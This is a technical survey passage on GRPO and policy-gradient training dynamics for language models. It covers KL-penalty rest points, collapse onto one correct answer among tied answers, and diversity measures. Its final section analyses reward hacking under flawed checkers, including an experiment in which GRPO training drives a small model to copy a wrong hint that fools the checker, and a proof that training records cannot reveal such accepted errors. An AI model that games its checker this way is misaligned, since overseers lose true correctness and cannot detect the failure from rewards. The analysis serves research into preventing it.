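In *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) extend the linear rate to answers that share parameters. Their policies are log-linear, meaning each answer's probability is proportional to its reference weight times $e^{\langle\theta,\,g(a)\rangle}$, where $g(a)$ lists the answer's features. They assume exact gradients, a fixed reference distribution and continuous time. They also assume that a linear function of the features can represent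 the value of every answer under every policy, apart from a constant that may differ between situations.

Their remaining condition keeps the parameters bounded. For each relevant direction in parameter space, the answers whose features point furthest in that direction must have zero total probability under the reference policy. Moving far in any such direction then concentrates the policy on increasingly rare answers, so the divergence grows without limit and the penalty eventually outweighs any gain in reward. Chen and colleagues give an example where the condition fails. With certain tent-shaped features on the interval from 0 to 1, moving the parameters to infinity only concentrates the policy on the middle third, and the divergence never exceeds $\log 3$.

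The condition also fails for any finite set of answers that each have positive reference probability, since at least one of them must be the furthest in a given direction. A language model with a length limit has finitely many answers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In *Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized MDPs with Neural Network Approximation*, Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues (2022) come closer to a language model in one respect, by studying an infinitely wide neural network with one hidden layer. They prove exponential convergence to a unique optimum, but their proof needs a second, sufficiently strong penalty on the distribution of the network's weights. Their proof then holds even if the penalty on the policy is zero.

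### Dividing by the standard deviation moves the rest point

By the earlier formulas, the GRPO advantages of a right and a wrong answer differ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group, while their raw rewards differ by 1. The difference in advantages is at least 2 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so the same $\beta$ restrains GRPO less than it would restrain training on the raw rewards.

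Mroueh turns this into a recursion over rounds of training. Each round computes the advantages from the previous policy's success probability $p_{n-1}$. It then finds the policy that maximises the average advantage minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the fixed reference. The solution is again the reweighted reference, with advantages in place of rewards. Adding up the probabilities of the right answers gives $p_n = F(p_{n-1})$, where

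$$F(p) = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(-\dfrac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)+\varepsilon}}\right)}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A rest point of the recursion is a value with $p = F(p)$. At least one exists, because $F$ is continuous and maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself.

Every rest point is above the starting success rate if that rate is strictly between 0 and 1. The exponential is always below 1, so the denominator is always below $1 + (1-p_{\text{ref}})/p_{\text{ref}} = 1/p_{\text{ref}}$. Hence $F(p) > p_{\text{ref}}$ for every $p$, so the success rate is above its starting value after every round and at any rest point.

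Near a rest point $p^*$, each round multiplies a small error by the slope of $F$, which is

$$F'(p^*) = \frac{2p^*-1}{2\beta\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}}$$

when $\varepsilon$ is negligible. The recursion converges to $p^*$ from nearby if this slope lies between −1 and 1, or equivalently if

$$\beta > \frac{|2p^*-1|}{2\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}}.$$

With $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, the recursion has three rest points: a stable one near 0.681 (slope 0.39), an unstable one near 0.935 (slope 1.76), and a stable one extremely close to 1. Starting from 0.2, the recursion overshoots to 0.753 in the first round, then falls to 0.717 and 0.697, and converges to 0.681. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore moves the endpoint well above the ordinary penalised optimum of 0.405.

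The recursion can also oscillate instead of settling, as it does in Mroueh's simulation with $\beta = 5$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.001$. The nearby rest point is a success rate of about 0.86%, where the recursion has a slope of about −1.06, so each round overshoots by slightly more than the previous error. The success rate ends up alternating between roughly 0.2% and 6%.

Real training doesn't solve each round exactly. With large groups and no penalty, small GRPO steps climb the earlier objective $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, which Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, also derive. Subtracting the penalty on the two-answer prompt gives the objective

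$$2\arcsin\sqrt p - \beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Setting the derivative in the ODE to zero gives $p = F(p)$ again, so small steps have the same interior rest points as Mroueh's recursion, but not the same stability. If the slope of $F$ at a rest point is below −1, exact rounds oscillate, while the ODE's solution still converges because it stops rising when it reaches the rest point.

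Under GRPO, this objective can have more than one local maximum. At $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, it equals 1.40 at $p = 0.681$, falls to 1.35 at 0.935 and rises to 1.53 at 1. Training that starts from the reference policy comes to rest at 0.681, which is only a local maximum. A policy that started above 0.935 would go to 1 instead, even with the same reward, penalty and reference.

### Small groups and GRPO's actual penalty

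The rest point at 1 depends on assuming very large groups. In a group of $G$ answers with a single success or a single failure, the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by a finite amount, $G/\sqrt{G-1}$. Averaging over all groups, including those that give no signal, leaves an effective difference of at most about $\sqrt{G-1}$ near a corner. The KL penalty's pull grows without limit there, so it eventually exceeds the reward's pull.

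Most implementations also use a different penalty. For each sampled answer, *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO charges

$$\rho - \log\rho - 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}.$$

The average of this penalty over the policy's own answers is exactly $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. But an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*. The optimiser differentiates the formula while treating the sampled answers as fixed, so it ignores the effect of $\theta$ on which answers the policy gives. When the current and previous policies are the same, the resulting gradient is that of the reverse divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$.

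Their rest points satisfy

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-A(y)/\beta},$$

where $A(y)$ is the answer's average advantage, measured so that its mean under the policy is zero. The factor $1/(1-A/\beta)$ replaces the exponential. For two answers and large groups, this simplifies to

$$\beta(p-p_{\text{ref}}) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The left side is a straight line through zero at $p_{\text{ref}}$. The right side is a semicircle that falls to zero at $p=1$, so the two cross exactly once. The reverse divergence therefore removes the extra rest points even when groups are large. For the running example, the solution is 0.670.

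The following table gives the rest points for $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$. The values for groups of 16 come from averaging the advantages over all possible numbers of right answers in a group.

| Reward part of the update | Exact KL penalty | GRPO's usual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, or GRPO with groups of 2 | 0.405 | 0.447 |
| GRPO with groups of 16 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| GRPO with very large groups | 0.681 or 1, depending on the start | 0.670 |

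Groups of two give the same result as unnormalised rewards. This is because a mixed pair always has advantages of +1 and −1, and the policy produces such a pair with probability $2p(1-p)$. With groups of 16, the rest point near 1 disappears. It returns with groups of 64, at about 0.998.

GRPO's usual penalty does little to hold back rare answers. Vojnovic and Yun show that, in the large-group limit, the better of two answers rests at a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$ for any nonzero reference probability. At $\beta = 0.04$, the default in the training library TRL at the time, this bound is 0.998. It holds even for a right answer with a reference probability of one in a million, although the plateau described earlier could keep a real run far below it.

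### Do trained models stop where the formulas predict?

Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on the GSM8K word problems, using groups of 16, $\beta = 0.1$ and ten optimisation steps per batch. Mroueh estimated the success rate on each of the 1,319 test questions from 50 sampled answers. After one pass through the training questions, the average success rate had risen from 21% to 37.5%.

Mroueh also plotted the success rates of a few randomly chosen questions during training. Some rose quickly to 1, others oscillated, and those that started at zero hardly changed. The average distance from the predicted rest points shrank at first, then levelled off. Mroueh attributes the remaining gap to computational and statistical errors, and proves that if the accumulated error in the policy has a finite limit $\delta^*$, the success rate ends up within $2\delta^*$ of the rest point.

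The rise in success agrees with the theory, but the test is only a weak check on where the rest point is. At $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds shift by at least 20, so the predicted rest point is above 99.9999% for any question that the initial model solves even once in 50 attempts. The recursion can't explain the oscillations, because it goes almost straight to 1 at this setting. They could be sampling error, which is about 7 percentage points at a 50% success rate, or interference from training on other questions.

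The stuck questions probably reflect slow learning from rare successes rather than a rest point at zero. Mroueh takes them as confirmation, since the recursion stays at zero if $p_{\text{ref}} = 0$. But failing all 50 attempts doesn't establish that $p_{\text{ref}} = 0$, because a model with a true success rate of 1% does so about 61% of the time. Even for a true rate of one in 100,000, the predicted rest point at $\beta = 0.1$ is above 99.9%.

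Mroueh's theory also leaves out clipping and assumes that each round finds the best of all possible policies. Ten gradient steps on a small network fall far short of that. The theory also uses the exact KL penalty, but with GRPO's usual penalty the large-group prediction would still be 99% or more.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports a sharper test of the effect of standardisation. Its reward includes a diversity bonus instead of a KL penalty, but the bonus also creates a rest point where two answers keep positive probability. At one group size, the best answer's predicted share was 0.875 without division by the standard deviation and 0.686 with it. A trained Qwen3.5-9B model reached 0.695. At another group size, the predictions were 0.792 without division and 0.713 with it, and the model reached 0.717. In this controlled task, the rest-point calculation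 that included the division predicted the model's endpoint to within about 0.01.

### Fixed and moving references

All the rest points with a KL penalty assume that the reference stays fixed. Some methods instead penalise distance from the previous policy. If each round solves this problem exactly, the policy after $n$ rounds is

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{n-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{n r(y)/\beta}.$$

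If the reference moves to the latest policy after every round, $n$ rounds produce the same policy as one round with a fixed reference and a penalty of $\beta/n$, so the penalty's effect fades as training continues. In the running example with ordinary rewards, a fixed reference holds $p$ at 0.405 indefinitely. With the moving reference, $p$ is 0.405, 0.649 and 0.834 after the first three rounds, and 0.9998 after ten.

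A KL penalty toward the previous policy has no effect if the reference is updated after every gradient step, because the penalty's gradient is zero when the two policies are identical. PPO's clipping can slow the policy down, but it doesn't pull it back toward the original model.

A reference that slowly follows the policy doesn't fix the endpoint either. Suppose the reference's logit on the two-answer prompt continually moves toward the policy's. The policy stops moving only when its logit is $1/\beta$ above the reference's, while the reference stops only when the two logits are equal. These conditions can't both hold, so there is no finite resting point.

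Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, describe a trade-off in choosing a reference model when training image generators. A fixed reference becomes a poor stand-in for the current model as training goes on, so some methods update it periodically. But if the reference follows the model too closely, the model can drift further with each update and exploit flaws in the reward. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a moving reference for their main objective and add a KL penalty toward the original model, with a strength that adapts to the reward. They report less reward hacking, judged by preference measures not used in training.

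*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) takes the opposite view of a fixed anchor, arguing that it forces a trade-off between stability and reward. Its method has the reference model make minimal corrections to the policy's outputs, so the constraint tightens when outputs get worse and loosens when they improve. In dialogue and programming tasks, policies reached substantially higher rewards and remained stable while moving far from the reference model. Higher reward is what one would expect from loosening the anchor, and it doesn't by itself show that the answers are better. (Whether a KL penalty prevents over-optimisation depends on how true reward changes along the way.)

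Some developers drop the KL penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers from 2025 that found better performance without one. Without the penalty, the original model affects the endpoint only as the starting point for training.

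## When several answers earn the same reward, which one survives?

A geometry problem may have an algebraic solution and a visual one, and a checker that tests only the final number gives both a reward of 1. A policy that always gives the algebraic solution is then optimal, as is one that always gives the visual solution or any mixture of the two. These optimal policies form a continuous set, and the objective alone doesn't determine which of them training approaches, because that also depends on the path training takes and the noise in its updates.

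### Two equations, two predictions

Suppose a policy gives right answer $a$ 30% of the time, right answer $b$ 20% of the time, and a single wrong answer the remaining 50%. Among the right answers, $a$ has a share of 0.6 and $b$ has a share of 0.4. If $w$ is the probability of the wrong answer, the average reward is $\bar r = 1-w$.

Under the replicator equation, each answer's probability grows in proportion to its advantage over the average:

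$$\dot p_a = p_a(r_a-\bar r), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = r_a-r_b = 0.$$

The ratio of $a$ to $b$ stays at 1.5 while the wrong answer disappears, so the policy ends at 60% $a$ and 40% $b$. The natural policy gradient follows this equation because it raises each logit at a rate equal to the reward.

Ordinary gradient ascent on separate logits has an extra factor of $p_a$:

$$\dot\theta_a = p_a(r_a-\bar r) = w\,p_a, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = w\,(p_a-p_b).$$

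Now the likelier answer becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward. The quantity $e^{-\theta_a}$ falls at the rate $w/\sum_y e^{\theta_y}$, which is the same for every right answer, so the difference $e^{-\theta_b}-e^{-\theta_a}$ never changes. The likelier answer's logit, $\theta_a$, goes to infinity because $w$ falls only like $1/t$ and the updates add up without limit. The other logit, $\theta_b$, must then stay finite to keep the difference constant. In the example, $e^{\theta_b}$ can at most triple while $e^{\theta_a}$ grows without bound, so the probability of the initially likelier answer tends to 1.

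It takes a long time to get there, because the push toward the favourite fades as mistakes disappear:

| Probability of the wrong answer | Favourite's share of right answers, replicator equation | Favourite's share of right answers, logit gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 60% | 69% |
| 1% | 60% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 97% |

The last column also holds for the average GRPO update without a KL penalty, because that update multiplies all the logit pushes by a common factor.

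Published analyses disagree partly because they start from different equations. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) assume the replicator equation and replace the reward with a score specific to each training method. GRPO is the only one of their three methods with neutral drift, because it gives all correct answers the same score. For STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, the score is proportional to the answer's share of the correct answers, so the most likely one displaces the others. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the score falls as a correct answer becomes more likely, which pushes the correct answers toward equal probability.

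The contrast between STaR and GRPO comes from those scores. If $Z$ is the total probability of right answers, imitating the model's own right answers gives an average gradient of $\nabla Z/Z$. This is the REINFORCE gradient divided by $Z$, so with gradient steps on logits, imitation and REINFORCE follow the same average path.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, assume gradient steps on separate logits. For a group of $K$ samples, they find that the log-ratio of the probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$ of two right answers changes on average by $\eta A^+K(p_a-p_b)$, where $A^+$ is the advantage of a right answer. They conclude that the ratio diverges at an accelerating pace. To reach this conclusion, they treat $A^+$ as constant, but in GRPO it shrinks to zero as wrong answers disappear.

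### When only noise decides

If the average update leaves the ratio alone, sampling noise still moves it. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model this with the Wright–Fisher diffusion from population genetics, which describes how a gene's frequency wanders when each generation draws its genes at random from the one before. In their version, an update on a batch of $B$ answers shifts each probability by $\eta$ times the gap between the answer's frequency in the batch and its probability. For two right answers and no wrong one, small steps give

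$$dp = \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}\,p(1-p)}\;dW,$$

where $p$ is the share of the first answer and $dW$ is a random kick with mean zero and variance $dt$, in units of ODE time.

There is no drift, yet the diversity disappears. Each update multiplies the expected value of $p(1-p)$ by $1-\eta^2/B$, so that value shrinks to zero and one answer takes over. Geneticists call this fixation. The expected share never changes, so an answer that starts at 0.6 wins with probability 0.6. The mean time to fixation is

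$$-\frac{2B}{\eta^2}\bigl[p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

updates. Starting from 0.6 at a step size of 0.1, that is about 2,200 updates with a batch of 16 and 8,600 with a batch of 64.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated 12 possible answers, 8 of them right. Under GRPO with batches of 16, the median run reached fixation after about 4,700 steps. With batches of 64, no run did within 5,000 steps. This agrees with the predicted effect of batch size. But the replicator rule they list for GRPO gives every right answer a fixed score and contains no sampled quantity, so it is unclear how the noise enters.

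The diffusion probably overstates the drift in real training, because it adds noise directly to the probabilities, whereas in REINFORCE the noise passes through the logits. With one sample per update and no baseline, the variance of the change in $p$ is about $4\eta^2p^3(1-p)^3$, compared with $\eta^2p(1-p)$ in the diffusion. At $p=0.99$, the REINFORCE variance is about 2,500 times smaller. GRPO has even less noise late in training, since a group of only right answers produces no update.

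### Does one answer have to win?

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) states a collapse theorem that doesn't depend on the Wright–Fisher model. In the theorem, a policy chooses among several equally good answers and one bad one, each with its own logit. If the policy is trained with REINFORCE or GRPO, using small enough steps and no KL penalty, it converges with probability one to a single good answer.

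The theorem assumes a property called self-enforcing: the average push on a good answer's logit is never negative and increases with that logit. The leading good answer therefore gains, on average, at least as much as the other good answers. The theorem also requires bounded updates and noise that persists until one answer dominates. In the proof, the bad answer disappears first because its logit can only fall. The remaining step is to show that the odds against the leading answer, $(1-p_{\max})/p_{\max}$, shrink on average at every update.

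That last step is wrong as written. When two good answers are equally likely and the chance of a bad one is negligible, a REINFORCE update with no baseline multiplies the ratio of the good answers' probabilities by $e^\eta$ or $e^{-\eta}$ with equal probability. The average factor is $\cosh\eta$, which is greater than 1, so the odds against either answer rise on average.

The conclusion still holds for GRPO, but the argument is different. Only groups that contain both right and wrong answers change the logits, and each such update favours the leading answer on average. Wrong answers become rarer but never disappear, so these updates continue forever and their average effect eventually outweighs the noise.

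It is more doubtful that REINFORCE without a baseline settles permanently on one answer. With two good answers and no bad one, the gap between their logits is a martingale, meaning its expected change at each step is zero, and its jumps don't shrink to zero while the gap stays finite. By a standard theorem, such a gap swings arbitrarily far in both directions infinitely often. At any given point late in training, the policy almost certainly gives one answer nearly every time, but the answer it favors keeps changing, at longer and longer intervals.

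Lochab and colleagues tested the self-reinforcing mechanism on a softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They ran GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds each:

| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Winner in five runs | Final entropy among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The initial favourite every time | 16% of the maximum |
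| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The initial favourite every time | 32% of the maximum |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | First output three times, the others once each | Not given as a number |

Entropy here measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the correct outputs. The two entropy values correspond to the favourite having roughly 96% and 90% of that probability. Under the Wright–Fisher model with no drift, the initial favourite would win only about 57% and 41% of the time, so ten wins out of ten are strong evidence for the logit equation. From an equal start, noise puts one output ahead and the drift then increases its lead.

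### A KL penalty restores the starting proportions

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy determines how the optimal policy divides probability among equally rewarded answers. Each right answer's reference probability is multiplied by the same factor, so answers that start at 0.6 and 0.4 also end in that proportion. Dang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE whenever the run converges. Before convergence, the logit gradient can still favour the likelier answer, so a run that stops early may produce a less diverse policy than the one it would have converged to.

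In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same multiplication but call it reinforcement bias and present it as a cause of collapse. A likelier right answer does gain more percentage points, as they say, but the ratio between right answers doesn't change, so this effect alone can't reduce diversity among them.

Their other mechanism, selection bias, can favor some right answers over others. They assume that training rewards only the right answers that appear in a sample from the original model. A right answer with a probability of one in a thousand appears in a sample of 64 only about 6% of the time. If it doesn't appear, they treat it as wrong, and it loses ground to the right answers that did.

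### One try and many tries

Researchers often measure diversity with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. For a problem with success rate $\rho$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-\rho)^k.$$

This formula depends only on the total probability of right answers, so collapse onto one right answer doesn't lower pass@k on that problem. It can lower pass@k on other problems if the favoured method fails there and the model no longer samples alternatives.

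Average pass@k over problems can thus rise at $k=1$ and fall at larger $k$. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its average pass@1 is 50% and its average pass@8 is 99.6%. If training moves the success rates to 100% and 10%, average pass@1 rises to 55% while average pass@8 falls to 78%. Dang and colleagues express this as an upper bound on average pass@k that falls as success rates vary more between problems.

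Training Qwen-2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with PPO kept improving pass@1 but sometimes lowered pass@k at larger $k$. The earlier supervised fine-tuning also contributed, since pass@k at larger $k$ had already peaked early and then declined during that stage. In Gemma-2-2B, longer supervised training also reduced the variety of final answers, arithmetic steps and meaning across 100 sampled solutions per question.

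Yue and colleagues (2025) are usually cited for the broader claim, as summarised by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, that reinforcement learning mostly reweights solutions the model could already produce, which raises first-try success without adding new strategies. Later researchers disagree about what causes the loss of coverage and whether it is avoidable. Lochab and colleagues attribute it to an objective that doesn't distinguish between correct answers, and they train without a KL penalty, but Gai and colleagues derive the effect from an objective that includes one. Gai and colleagues also dispute that better coverage must reduce first-try accuracy, because their modified reward improved both.

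### Changing the equation

An entropy bonus of strength $\varepsilon$ adds $-\varepsilon\log(p_a/p_b)$ to the replicator equation for the log-ratio, which pulls equally rewarded answers toward equal probability. The bonus also raises the probability of wrong answers. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar therefore add a penalty for concentrating on correct answers that resemble each other. In their 12-answer simulation, their method kept all three groups of correct strategies and left almost no probability on wrong answers across a broad range of settings. They didn't test it on a language model.

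Gai and colleagues change the rewards of right and wrong answers in opposite ways. From a right answer's reward they subtract a term proportional to the answer's log-probability, which gives rarer right answers a larger reward. To a wrong answer's reward they add such a term, with the aim of improving accuracy. A simplified version in their theory changes only the reward of right answers, subtracting $\gamma\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ratio of two right answers at the optimum becomes

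$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)}\right)^{1-\gamma/\beta}.$$

Shares of 60% and 40% become about 55% and 45% at $\gamma=\beta/2$, and equal at $\gamma=\beta$. Gai and colleagues report that the full method, which changes both rewards, improves both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They report gains of up to 6.7% on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. When they instead gave rarer answers a bonus whether right or wrong, results improved on Countdown but worsened on MATH500, a benchmark of competition problems.

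*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (UCPO) penalises deviations from equal probability among the right answers. Let $q_a$ be answer $a$'s share of the right answers and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty. With separate logits, gradient ascent on the UCPO objective gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (1-\tau-Z)(q_a-q_b).$$

At $\tau=0.2$, the setting listed for the DeepSeek runs, the favourite still gains when the success probability $Z$ is below 80% and declines when $Z$ is above 80%.

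The practical version, which redistributes GRPO's total advantage among the sampled correct answers, is weaker. In the same two-answer model, it only slows the favoured answer's gain by a fifth. That result is at best a rough guide to language models, where almost every sampled solution is a different token sequence. The weights depend on the probabilities of whole sequences, so the least likely solution in a group can receive most of the redistributed advantage.

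Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems, using groups of eight. The table gives averages over five benchmarks:

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

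Coverage improved on all three models, but first-try accuracy fell by two points on the smallest. The largest highlighted gain, 10 points on AIME24, amounts to three more problems solved. Correct solutions also became more varied. The average share of mathematical expressions that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem rose from 0.182 to 0.215. However, UCPO's average pass@64 was only 0.2 to 0.8 points above that of the best other method for preserving diversity on each model.

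## When does training on a flawed checker end in reward hacking?

If a unit test misses a bug, it passes the buggy program every time, so that program earns as much reward as a correct one. This is another tie between equally rewarded answers, except that one of them is wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses "hack" to mean a wrong answer that the checker accepts, without implying any intent to cheat.

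### Hackable pairs of rewards

Reward hacking is a rise in proxy reward accompanied by a fall in true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when it can happen. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

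where $J$ is the expected reward. One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

The second proxy stops being safe once the robot can choose at random. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner and earns 0.5 from the proxy. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 but earns 1, so the proxy rewards the worse policy more. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all random policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the policy does each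 thing, so unless two rewards point in the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. Safe proxies exist for finite sets of policies, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem. A language model's policies form a continuous family, so that result offers little reassurance about RLHF.

Any checker with a hack is therefore hackable. A policy that gives a right answer half the time and a rejected one otherwise has a reward of 0.5. One that gives a right answer 40% of the time and a hack 60% of the time has a reward of 1. But the definition only establishes that a bad path exists, and training might not take it. (A rival definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below that of a base policy.)

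### Why repeated errors are different

When a checker's errors are random, right answers still earn more reward on average as long as the checker is better than chance. But a checker that repeats the same error can give a wrong answer full reward every time. If it also accepts every right answer, every mixture of right answers and these wrong answers earns the maximum reward of 1 and is a rest point. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of checker errors, concludes that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error, though it describes the evidence for this as strong only in a narrow set of settings.

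### How the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues ask which way the mixture moves during training. They divide answers into right ($G$), hacked ($H$) and rejected ($N$), and assume that the checker rejects no right answers. Let $p = p_G + p_H$ be the probability that an answer is accepted, and $q = p_H/p$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Training follows the exact gradient of the reward, $\dot\theta = \nabla p$.

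For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction that raises the group's probability fastest in proportion to its size. The log-odds of a hack among accepted answers, $z = \log(p_H/p_G)$, then change at the rate

$$\dot z = \langle s_H - s_G,\ \nabla p\rangle.$$

There are two ways to write $\nabla p$. Adding up the accepted groups gives $\nabla p = p\,[(1-q)s_G + q\,s_H]$. Because all probabilities sum to one, it also equals $-(1-p)s_N$. Multiplying the first expression by $1-p$ and the second by $p$, then adding, gives

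$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,[(1-q)s_G + q\,s_H - s_N].$$

Substituting this into $\dot z$ and collecting terms leaves

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Bigl[\underbrace{\langle s_H-s_G,\ s_G-s_N\rangle}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Bigr].$$

Hacks make up a share $q$ of the rewarded answers, so training reinforces whatever distinguishes them from right answers in proportion to $q$. This effect is the hack bias term. It is never negative, and it creates a feedback loop in which a larger share of hacks produces a stronger push toward hacks.

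Leakage can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over right answers. This can happen if most rejected answers are long, honest attempts with a mistake, while the hacks are short. Training the policy away from the rejected attempts then also moves it away from right answers, which look much the same. Negative leakage works against hack bias and can outweigh it.

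If the two average directions $s_H$ and $s_G$ are equal, both terms vanish and the hacked share does not change. The factor $p(1-p)$ also slows all change as acceptance approaches 100%.

A growing hacked share doesn't necessarily reduce correctness, because acceptance is growing as well. The probability of a right answer changes at the rate

$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q.$$

The first term is the gain from wider acceptance, and the second is the loss to hacks. Reward rises while correctness falls if and only if the loss is larger than the gain.

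With one answer of each kind and separate logits, leakage is $-1$ and hack bias is $2q$, so the likelier of the two accepted answers gains, as in the earlier example of two tied answers. Starting from the same probabilities, but with the 30% answer now a hack and the 20% answer right, the equation gives:

| Accepted answers | Hacked share of accepted answers | Right answers | ODE time |
|---|---|---|---|
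| 50% | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| 85% | 67% | 28% | 6 |
| 99% | 83% | 17% | 65 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% | 560 |

Correctness improves at first, peaks when the checker accepts about 85% of answers, and then declines toward zero. Most of the decline happens while the reward curve is almost flat. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, hacking begins only after acceptance passes 98%, when correctness falls below its starting value.

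### The prediction in small experiments

Moya and colleagues first tested the equation on an artificial problem with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each, where they could compute gradients exactly. The answers shared four parameters, and the checker accepted two thirds of the answers at the start. Leakage begins at $-1$ and hack bias at $4q$, so the hacked share should grow at first if it starts above 25%.

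With a starting share of 0.1, reward and correctness rose together. With 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and with 0.5 it fell throughout. A small neural network gave the same three patterns.

The rejected answers also mattered, although they receive no reward. With the hacked share starting at 0.3, changing only the features of the rejected answers moved the initial leakage from $+1$ to $-3$. Correctness began to decline almost immediately at $+1$ but never declined at $-3$. So two checkers with the same error rates, applied to policies with the same success rates, can lead to opposite results.

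In the language-model test, Qwen2-0.5B had to turn six digits into twelve using a replacement table, but the checker read only the last two digits. Every prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could hack the checker by copying the hint. After supervised training on a mixture of right, hacked and rejected answers, the model was right 30.5% of the time and hacked 39.1% of the time. Twenty rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty then raised the share of answers the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell to 2.2%. When supervised training used a second mixture, the correct share fell from 31.2% to 0.5% after GRPO.

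This is much worse than the calculation with separate logits suggests. From the first starting point, that calculation still gives about 27% right answers when acceptance reaches 99.4%. Shared parameters probably explain the difference, since copying the hint is a single behavior that works on every prompt. However, both experiments started with more hacks than right answers, so they don't test whether a language model that starts with mostly right answers would keep giving them.

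### The training record can't tell hacks from right answers

If we swap the labels in the table's example, so that the right answer starts at 30% and the hack at 20%, acceptance follows the same curve, but right answers approach 100%. Someone who sees only the rewards can't tell the two runs apart.

Moya and colleagues prove that recording more of a training run doesn't help detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. Their record contains every prompt, answer, reward, gradient and parameter value. Suppose training runs twice with the same random choices, once with labels that make every accepted answer right and once with labels that make some wrong. Both runs start from the same policy, so they sample the same answer. The checker doesn't use the true labels, so it returns the same reward, and the update is the same. This holds at every step, so the two records are identical, and any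 alarm based on the record alone must go off in both cases or in neither.

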